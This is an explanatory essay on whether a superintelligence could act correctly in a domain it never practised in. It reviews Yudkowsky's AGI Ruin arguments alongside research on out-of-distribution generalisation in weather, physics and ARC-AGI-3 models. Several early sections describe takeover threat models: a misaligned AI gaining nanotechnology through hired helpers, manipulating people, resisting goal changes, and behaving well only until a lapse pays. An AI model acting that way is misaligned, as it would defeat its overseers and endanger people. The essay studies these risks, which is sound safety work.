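# Can a superintelligent AI succeed in a new domain on its first attempt?

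## The argument and the separate claims in it

AI safety theorists disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could do something new correctly on its first attempt, without practice. Part of the dispute is about what such a system would have the power to build or bring about in a field where it had never had the chance to fail and try again. The rest is about whether its developers could trust it there, since they would have observed it only in safer settings.

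The argument that set the terms of the dispute comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives forty-three numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across all fields as people do, will kill everyone. He posted it on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2022 and introduced it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin* keeps the original wording, and MIRI has since published an edited version with an introduction for newcomers. Items 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 form a connected argument about new domains.

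Yudkowsky's preamble limits his claim. He sets a low bar for success and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some great feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also does not call the problem impossible. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that with a century of unlimited retries they would find out for themselves which ideas work. He thinks people lack both the retries and the time.

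### Some terms

The argument uses a few ideas from machine learning, each of which has a counterpart in learning to drive. Training means adjusting a system's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs score well, much as a learner driver repeats a hill start until the car no longer rolls back. Feedback is any signal that a prediction or action was right or wrong, such as the car rolling back or the instructor braking. Engineers usually turn feedback into a loss, a number that rises as the output gets worse, and train the system to lower it.

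A distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from, and how often each occurs. In driving, for example, training might include forty hours on dry suburban streets, two in the rain and none on ice. Generalisation means performing correctly in cases that were not among the training examples. Handling a new junction that looks like fifty others is an easy case. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing correctly in situations unlike those in training, such as driving over a frozen mountain pass at night.

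An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, or at least does not work against them. An AI can be skilled without being aligned, just as a taxi driver may handle the car superbly and still take the long way round to run up the meter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include both skill and alignment in their definition of the task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it as getting useful work from a superintelligence, reliably and without a catastrophe.

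A trial is an attempt in the real world whose result the system can observe and learn from. A simulator is a program that predicts the result of an action well enough to be used in place of a trial. A board game can be simulated perfectly because its rules completely describe how it works.

### The argument in five premises

1. Machines can learn from less evidence than people need (item 1). Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to study. He infers that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets a ceiling.

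2. A strong enough system could reach decisive technology through ordinary channels (item 2). In his scenario, a system with nothing more than an internet connection uses commercial services and an unwitting human helper to obtain its first molecular machines, and from there gains power that no longer depends on people.

3. Safety must be right on the first critical try (item 3). That is the first time an AI runs at a level where, if misaligned, it could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

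4. Nobody can train safety by running the lethal cases (item 10). Training needs an output, someone to judge it, and a correction. If the output kills or deceives the judges, no correction follows. Developers must therefore train under conditions where a misaligned system does little harm, and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to conditions where it could do a great deal.

5. A system that cannot generalise far cannot build nanotechnology (item 11), because "it would be too expensive to run a million training runs" of failing at it. Molecular nanotechnology here means proposed machines built atom by atom or molecule by molecule, including machines that build others. Whether such machines are feasible is itself in dispute.

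Yudkowsky concludes from these points that an AI strong enough to matter will have to act, and stay aligned, in situations well outside its training.

Item 1 includes a theoretical bound on how little evidence could be enough. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely, and each bit can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the rival hypotheses. Twenty halvings are therefore enough to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Someone who could only try the hypotheses one at a time might need hundreds of thousands of attempts. But the bound is for an ideal reasoner, and to come near it, a system must find questions that split the hypotheses evenly and be able to get the answers with little time or effort.

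AlphaZero played millions of games, so it did not learn from little evidence in that sense. Item 1 uses the program to show that human performance is not an upper limit. Item 11 is about the almost unlimited number of quick, harmless failures that AlphaZero could learn from and a builder of nanotechnology could not. As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory needs a week to make one molecular design and report the result. A million attempts in sequence would take about 19,000 years, and a thousand laboratories working in parallel would still need about 19 years.

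Besides cost, the list includes other obstacles to mass practice that are easy to confuse with it. Item 10 is about danger, since some failures would kill the people running the experiment. Item 11 adds a social obstacle. It says "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs" (the chips on which AI runs), because people would notice an early attempt and respond to it. Cheaper laboratories would help only with cost.

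The phrase "first critical try" covers more than an AI that has escaped. Yudkowsky's first example in item 3 is a system that can build a nanosystem and whose developers have told it to build one. His other examples are systems that could get online without permission and pay someone to assemble the ingredients, build something smarter than themselves on hacked computers, manipulate people through any two-way channel, or improve themselves until they could do such things. The try is critical because a system with these abilities is running, even if it has not attempted anything yet.

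*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents this premise as a gap between a "before" and an "after", in a passage that Steven Adler quotes in his review. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

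### The dilemma in item 11

Yudkowsky grants that a weak AI can be harmless, but he argues that building only weak systems would not help because somebody else would build a stronger one, perhaps six months or two years later. In items 5 to 7, he argues that a careful developer must therefore carry out a "pivotal act", one large action that would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do this. His stock example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says that he does not advocate it and means it only as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take.

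Item 11 then presents the developer with a dilemma. If the system's ability stays close to its training, it will be useless for problems like nanotechnology, which it could not practise. It will then be too weak for a pivotal act, and the danger from the next developer will remain. If its ability reaches far beyond its training, it may be strong enough to help, but its alignment must also carry over to a domain where nobody trained or checked that alignment.

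| | Ability stays near training | Ability carries far |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment stays near training** | Too weak to help; others build something stronger | Catastrophe |
| **Alignment carries far** | Safe, but too weak to help; others build something stronger | The outcome that developers need |

The table shows that the argument depends heavily on the need for a pivotal act. Without that premise, a developer could stay in the situation described in the left-hand column without that being a defeat. If its premises hold, item 11 establishes that alignment must generalize as far as ability does, but not how likely it is to do so. Yudkowsky argues for pessimism on that point in items 12, 21 and 22, where he says that a rise in intelligence is itself a large distribution shift and that ability generalizes further than alignment.

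### Four claims that can come apart

The five premises contain at least four claims that need to be judged separately. Someone who reads the premises quickly is likely to accept or reject them all together.

Ability without trial is the claim that a system can gain real competence in a domain where it has never practised, by reasoning from what it already knows. Ability on the first attempt is the stronger claim that its first full attempt will work. For example, a system that has never made a molecular machine might produce designs that each have a one in ten chance of working. That would be remarkable compared with blind guessing, but its first attempt would probably fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with forty-four, so the system could do far more with a few dozen tries than with one.

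Safety over the same distance is the claim that an AI must behave well wherever its ability extends. Ability and good behaviour are different properties, so evidence about how far one extends is not automatically evidence about the other. Yudkowsky (2026) gives an everyday example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Lending a man ten dollars cannot show whether he is fit to look after a billion. He may be the same man, with the same intelligence, both times, but he can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

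Finality of failure is the claim that a bad enough error leaves nobody to correct it. In the words of item 3, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Finality reverses the arithmetic of repeated attempts. A design that works one time in ten becomes a near-certain success if the builder can keep going. An AI that behaves safely nine times in ten, in runs where a single lapse is fatal, has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten of them, if each run is a fresh draw. (It may not be. A system with good aims might be safe every time, and one with bad aims might only be waiting.)

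Novelty and finality are separate properties, as commenters on *Irretrievability* pointed out. One proposed that the less a try resembles all earlier tries combined, the more it counts as a "first". Another called a try critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts, and gave the example of defending against an asteroid. If engineers can launch an interceptor, see it miss and launch another, the asteroid sets a time limit. If their only defence is a shield close to the Earth, they learn whether it works when the asteroid arrives, when it is too late to try again.

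Experts accept some of the premises and dispute others. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team commented anonymously on each item in the list. Items 1 and 2 were among those that drew the most agreement. Respondents also said they "mostly agree" with item 3, which the team labelled "Can't iterate on dangerous domains", but there were complaints that the wording is misleading or that the claim is a truism on one reading. One respondent rejected item 10 outright, asking why anyone should count on behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions when developers could optimise for what they want in those conditions. Responses to item 11 ranged from agreement to "mostly disagree". The team labelled it "Sim to real is hard", which narrows it to the step from simulation to reality, whereas Yudkowsky's text covers any cheap, safe training environment.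 The team also found that people often accepted a statement as written but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

### Four grades of prior testing

"Without practice" and "on the first try" can describe very different situations, depending on what information the system has before it acts. Four cases need to be distinguished.

1. No relevant observations. A traveller must greet a host correctly in a country about whose customs he has never heard a word. However clever he is, he can only guess.

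2. Existing observations only. Nobody has run a new test, but the old data may already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as their example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on their book's website. Einstein's theory correctly gave the drift in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory got wrong and which astronomers had measured before Einstein wrote. Careful thinkers, they say, could tell that he was right before anyone photographed the eclipse of May 1919 to check.

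3. Tests of parts but no full trial. Space probes belong here. Before NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, its engineers had the experience of earlier probes, test chambers on the ground and an excellent command of the physics. They lost contact with the probe after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess afterwards, as Yudkowsky tells it in *Irretrievability*, was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which gathered in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced those eleven months.

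4. Repeated full trials. Software engineers write something that half works, run it, repair what broke and run it again, many times a day. AlphaZero's games against itself are the extreme case.

Item 11 rules out grade 4 for a nanotechnology builder only in the form of full trials run cheaply and in large numbers. That does not put the builder at grade 1. A system trained on terabytes of internet text, as Yudkowsky imagines in item 10, would have read a good deal of chemistry. The item also leaves room for existing data, tests of components, and even a dozen complete attempts at a machine that fails harmlessly on a bench. A dozen runs and a million runs both count as "repeated full trials", and a fast learner may gain more from the first dozen than from the rest of the million.

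Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a civilisation of extremely intelligent reasoners must occasionally wait for experimental results. They claim that better thinking reduces how many experiments a reasoner needs and how long those experiments take.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky rejects the reading that alignment developers can learn nothing beforehand, and item 3 had already allowed that they can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Developers can run as many survivable experiments as they like, testing the parts and testing smaller systems whole, which puts them at grade 3. But he says they cannot run a full trial of a misaligned superintelligence and live to learn from it. A nanotechnology project could lose some months to a dozen failed machines on a bench and still continue, whereas alignment developers, if item 3 is right, could not recover from even one equivalent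 failure.

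## How to judge whether a domain is new to a system

An AI may know a good deal about a domain it has never practised in, so lack of practice alone does not determine how new the domain is to it. A domain can be new in at least four senses, and a system may handle one kind of newness well and another badly.

### Four kinds of novelty

A new domain may contain familiar inputs in new proportions. Suppose the learner driver with forty hours on dry roads and two in the rain misjudges one junction in a hundred in the dry and one in five in the wet. Her error rate over all her practice is about 1.9 per cent. If she moves to a town where it rains half the time, the rate rises to 10.5 per cent, although she meets nothing new there. A good average can hide a weakness like this for a long time. Pangu-Weather, an AI forecasting model, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones between 2020 and 2024 better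 overall than physics-based models did, but it did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

Familiar parts may also form new combinations. The learner may have driven at night, in snow and with a trailer, but never with a trailer on a snowy night. Almost every situation is new in this sense. If a situation has ten features and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, and a million training examples cover at most one in ten thousand of them. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the parts interact in a way the training examples did not show than to ask whether the system has seen the exact case before.

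A domain may be new because its values lie beyond the range the system has seen. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 6 metres to stop from 20 miles an hour needs 13.5 metres from 30. A driver who knows only those two figures could draw a straight line through them and expect 43.5 metres at 70 miles an hour, when the true figure is 73.5. The straight line and the square rule both fit her two figures, so she would need data from a speed she hasn't tried to tell which is right.

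Finally, the rule that links cause to result may change. A British driver in France sees an ordinary road, but keeping left is now a mistake. More practice in Britain would only make her more confident in keeping left.

Whether a rule has changed can depend on how the learner describes the world. The rule that pressing the brake harder stops the car sooner holds on dry roads but fails on ice. An engineer who thinks in terms of friction between tyre and road needs no new rule for ice, because she already understands friction and ice just has very little of it. A domain can therefore be new to one system and familiar to another, depending on what each has learned. Molecular machines obey the same laws of physics as textbook chemistry, but a rule of thumb that a system learned from ordinary materials might still fail at the scale of single molecules.

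### A limit on what anyone can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what anyone can promise about a system that learned in one domain and works in another. They consider rules that sort inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter that one group of users trained and a new user adopts. Apart from a correction for the size of the samples, their result is:

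error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + d/2 + λ

The quantity d measures the difference between the domains. Any two rules that the system could have learned may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other. The value of d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. The value of λ is the lowest total error over both domains that any single rule achieves.

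Suppose a trained filter errs on 2 per cent of the old mail, d is 0.6, and the best single rule errs on 2 per cent of the old mail and 3 per cent of the new. Then λ is 5 per cent. The filter and the rule can disagree on at most 4 per cent of the old mail, because one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. Since d is 0.6, their disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher on the new mail, or 34 per cent. The rule is itself wrong on 3 per cent of the new mail, so the filter errs on at most 37 per cent of it. The formula gives the same limit, 2 + 30 + 5.

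This figure is an upper limit, and the filter might err on only 1 per cent of the new mail. If d were 1.6, the limit would rise to 87 per cent, which is hardly a guarantee, but the filter might still do well. A large distance between domains therefore doesn't prove that a system will fail. Low error in the old domain isn't enough to prove that it will succeed either, because the other two terms in the theorem may be large.

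Developers can estimate d without knowing any right answers in the new domain by training a program to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the program does, the further apart the domains are. To estimate λ, they need right answers from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough right answers to estimate λ accurately would not need to carry over a rule from the old domain.

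λ matters because the right answers can change even when the inputs do not. If the inputs look exactly the same but every right answer has flipped, d is zero. Any rule's errors in the two domains then add up to 100 per cent, so λ is 100 per cent and the bound guarantees nothing. Comparing the inputs would not reveal the change. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs ("covariate shift") and changes in the right answers for given inputs ("posterior drift").

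The theorem is also less useful for more flexible systems. If a system can express almost any rule, two of its possible rules will agree on every case in the old domain and on none in the new one, which pushes d towards 2. The ceiling then passes 100 per cent, however able the system is. A superintelligence would presumably be very flexible, so the theorem could not guarantee its skill or good behaviour in a new domain.

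The approach was better at ranking domains by distance than at estimating error. Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews on Amazon, using books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as old domains and clothing as the new one. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss. They say the curves they drew from the bound are not meant as estimates of the true error, but more distant domains did lead to more mistakes. Their analysis also found that, with constants close to those of the review data, even an unlimited supply of old examples was not worth using once about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain were available.

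### Why learning can reach beyond its examples at all

An older and broader objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, is that no learner can be good at everything. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of these theorems, which is that every learner gets an average of 50 per cent of unseen cases right across all possible problems with two answers.

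For example, suppose three switches control a lamp. Each can be up or down, so there are eight settings, and a system has seen whether the lamp is on in seven of them. Of the 256 possible rules for which settings turn the lamp on, two fit what the system has seen, and they differ only in the eighth setting. If all 256 rules are equally likely, any prediction about that setting has a 50% chance of being right, however intelligent the system is.

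So the theorem rules out a learner that beats guessing in every conceivable world. It would weaken Yudkowsky's argument only if the actual world were like a random draw from all of them, and the evidence is strongly against that. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by the length of the shortest program that can print the data. The chance that a thousand random binary digits can be printed by a program at least a hundred digits shorter is less than one in 10^29, whereas real data are easy to compress. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of figures on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the true answers over random ones. The language model GPT-3, without training for the task, also favoured number sequences that a short formula could generate, and its larger versions did so more strongly.

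Reusable structure in the world makes it possible to learn about unseen cases, but a given system may have learned the wrong structure. A preference for simple rules can mislead, as when a driver assumes that braking distance grows linearly with speed, when it grows with the square of speed. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish the theorem, which concerns whole learning problems, from a trained model's failure on inputs unlike its training data. Only experiments can show how well a particular system handles such inputs.

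### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI model on values beyond the range in its training data. The model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further. It is normally trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. The researchers removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a comparison set by deleting a quarter at random while keeping the strong storms. Two more sets lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

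The researchers trained five models on each of these sets and five on the full data, for a total of 25. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

The models trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Deleting training data at random did no harm. In forecasts from the models trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980. When started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, all their forecasts began with the storm weakening. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and these models scored about as well as the others on ordinary global weather.

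Models whose training data left out strong storms from only one ocean did much better on storms in that ocean. They forecast that every test storm would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the fully trained ones. They had learned from strong storms in other oceans, where the same physical processes drive storms.

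The training data without strong tropical storms still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues think this is because temperature differences between air masses drive such storms, and low pressure is not linked to high wind in the same way. The training data therefore covered pressures of 960 hectopascals, but not how such a pressure relates to wind in a tropical storm.

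They tested one fairly old model on one hazard, and expected newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) bears on that expectation. It compared the leading physics-based system that forecasts a range of possible outcomes with four AI systems that do the same. It took the record for each place and month from 1979 to 2021 and scored forecasts of new records on land in 2022, counting both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34 per cent better on heat beyond the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better on heat beyond it by two standard deviations (a measure of how much the monthly extreme usually varies). They also did better on cold, but the results for wind were mixed.

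*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) recounts that an earlier assessment by Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about record-breaking weather. Part of the difference comes from how forecasts are scored. Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, the best single forecast by the usual measure is 40. Anyone who then looks only at the days that reached 44 will find every forecast four degrees too low, even if 40 was the best possible forecast for each of those days.

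The 2026 result is still weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Only 28 readings, some perhaps from the same heatwave, passed the old heat record by two standard deviations. The physics-based system forecast such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI systems did better largely because they raised fewer false alarms. On those 28 readings, one of the best AI systems did about 18 per cent worse than the physics-based system by a related measure. For cold, the AI systems did do better on the record readings.

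Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, much as training on storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast storms in another. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) likewise finds AI ahead on record heat but leaves open whether such models can extrapolate beyond their training. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, operational AI models improved on the physics-based system more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. All these studies tested finished models without controlling their training data, so they are more useful for deciding which forecast to trust in 2026 than for judging whether a model can infer strong storms from weak ones. The experiment by Sun and colleagues remains the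 better test of that ability.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A system may predict well because it has found the law behind its data or a shortcut that works on cases like its training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a way to tell the difference. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

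Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A system that had found this law should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. The researchers gave their model the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system and trained it further to predict the others, which it did badly. They then trained it on forces from about nine thousand simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance. When a simple method that received the true masses and positions made the predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

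In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that the network's design had caused the failure. They used a simpler set of orbits and gave the network positions as continuous numbers, whereas Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins. They also added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network received. With only the last two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, and the network encoded the shape of the ellipse instead.

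The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a curve through a hundred points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by test score would therefore pick the network that had not found the force. But if a spacecraft on one of these orbits fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its past positions would give the wrong path, while the force law would still work once the thrust was added. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a system that finds the underlying law could handle cases far outside its training, but they did not test this. They also helped their network find Newton's law by choosing a window of two positions, because they knew the law needs no more.

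Newton's laws are in the training data of current language models, so the models do not have to rediscover them. Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict it at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet and a sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, so knowing a law evidently does not ensure that a model will recognise where it applies. But the trial was small, and all three models are well behind those of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about what reasoning models can now do.

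### ARC-AGI-3 and learning by acting

The best-known attempt to test AI on unfamiliar tasks is the ARC-AGI series, from the ARC Prize Foundation. In each puzzle in the first version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. AI systems scored below 20 per cent on it until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The second version has harder combinations of rules. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels add new mechanics.

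*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes them as a test of how efficiently a system acquires new skills in unfamiliar environments. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates with learning efficiency, and not simply on the share of games won. A 2025 preview of the benchmark gave systems plenty of room to experiment, allowing up to 96,000 steps in a single game (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025).

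The games are new to the system, but it can practise freely and gets feedback after every move. A high score is therefore evidence that a system learns quickly from trials, but not that it can act correctly before it has had any feedback. Fast learning is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that machines can learn from less evidence than people need. To test whether a system can act correctly without feedback, the organisers could give it a written description of a game or recordings of other players, ask for a complete sequence of moves, and score only its first submission.

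People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored almost nothing at the launch in March 2026. The March version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper reported 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision reported 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. The same model scored 97.5 per cent on the original grid puzzles.

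On 3 September, the Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and the Foundation treats this as the figure to compare with other models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The 37-point difference came from changing the software around the model, so how well a "system" handles a new game depends partly on whether that software counts as part of it.

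## What existing observations can settle

Unlike a player of an ARC-AGI-3 game, who can press a button and see what happens, a system that must act correctly the first time has only existing observations to work from. Its success depends partly on how much it can infer from them. Yudkowsky has long argued that people infer only a tiny fraction of what their data would allow. If he is right, a superintelligence might be able to answer from existing data questions that human scientists would test in a laboratory.

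### The stars and the apple

Yudkowsky made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, and people treat each change as a bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each.

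Within hours, scientists notice that the message is repetitive and that neighbouring cells resemble each other. After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, the scientists show brilliant students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the motion changes over time, which leads to a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

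Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. People have argued ever since about his next claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. He means only that the theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newtonian mechanics might rank higher. He adds that the system might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

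So he does not claim that three frames would prove general relativity, or even make it the most likely theory. But a good enough mathematician could write down the theory without seeing an apple, so the frames are evidence for it only if they raise its probability compared with other theories on the list.

### What forty bits can do

By the halving rule behind item 1, singling out one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses takes about 40 bits of evidence, because 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. A 640-by-480-pixel webcam image with 24 bits per pixel holds about 7.4 million bits. By this count, three frames would give a superintelligence about 22 million bits, more than half a million times as many as it needs.

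The count is misleading because, as Yudkowsky himself mentions, most of those bits may have nothing to do with the law of gravity. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it.

On average, a yes-or-no question can supply at most one bit, enough to rule out half the probability. If a question has a one in a thousand chance of the answer "yes", a "yes" would rule out 99.9 per cent of the probability and supply about ten bits, but the usual "no" rules out almost nothing. The average is about 0.011 bits, so a reasoner who could ask only such questions would need about 3,500 of them to collect 40 bits. Noise also reduces the average. A yes-or-no measurement that is right 80 per cent of the time supplies at most 0.28 bits on average, so collecting 40 bits would take at least 144 measurements.

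The hypotheses need not start out equally likely either. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a theory 40 bits longer than its rival starts out about a trillion times less likely. To catch up, it needs 40 bits of evidence favoring it over that rival, meaning observations that are about a trillion times more probable if it is true than if the rival is. No amount of evidence that both theories predict equally well will close the gap.

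### What three frames leave open

The best-known reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. He acknowledges that he is arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. In his version, three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple with one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He finds the weaker version of little interest because a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and he cares about whether the system could use what it had learned.

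He grants that the first few frames would teach a great deal. From two images of a slightly rotated apple, a system might work out that objects exist in three dimensions. The third frame matters because it reveals acceleration. At thirty frames a second, an apple that starts from rest is about 5 millimetres lower in the second frame and 22 millimetres lower in the third. After that, the returns fall quickly, and titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first twenty. (The later grids in Yudkowsky's story add less and less too.)

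Many theories predict the same fall. The camera could be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on every object with a force unrelated to mass. The images could also come from a simulation, like the computer-generated apple and grass in titotal's essay. He says the programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the system must assume that something out of view is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

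Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, since they show no sign of attracting each other. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds in a vacuum, it would move each apple by a little over a billionth of a metre. (The acceleration in titotal's essay is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the air.

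It is harder still to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are at most about one part in a billion, which over a fall of 22 millimetres is less than the width of an atom. The frames therefore contain essentially no evidence for one theory over the other, and the system's ranking of the two depends on which it found more plausible beforehand. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write only if we assume flat space, and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural. Yudkowsky's literal claim can still be true on those terms, but it would then show how many theories a superintelligence can keep in mind, and very little about what it can learn from a falling apple.

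An ideal reasoner like the one Yudkowsky describes faces another difficulty, because a law of physics does not predict any pixels by itself. A program that predicts them must also specify a planet, an apple, a camera and where the camera points, which may take far more bits than the law. Suppose Newton's law takes 1,000 bits and the description of the scene takes 500,000. A rival program might use a clumsy 5,000-bit rule for how red patches move down a screen, plus 200,000 bits to fill in the picture. The rival is 296,000 bits shorter, so the reasoner would initially consider it far more probable, even though its law is much worse.

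A rich enough video could reverse that order. If the longer program's model of planets and light predicts details that the shorter program has to list one by one, it could save more than 296,000 bits, since three frames contain 22 million. Describing the scene adds the same length to Newton's theory and Einstein's, because both need the planet and the camera, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. It does count against both when the alternative is a short description of the screen. Nobody has worked out the real lengths, so the argument is a reason for doubt but doesn't settle what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

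### Known laws and unknown particulars

As titotal acknowledges, any real AI would have more information than this one. He also accepts that an AI with internet access could look up general relativity and every other law it would need for practical purposes. Human scientists have already done the experiments, so the AI would start at grade 2.

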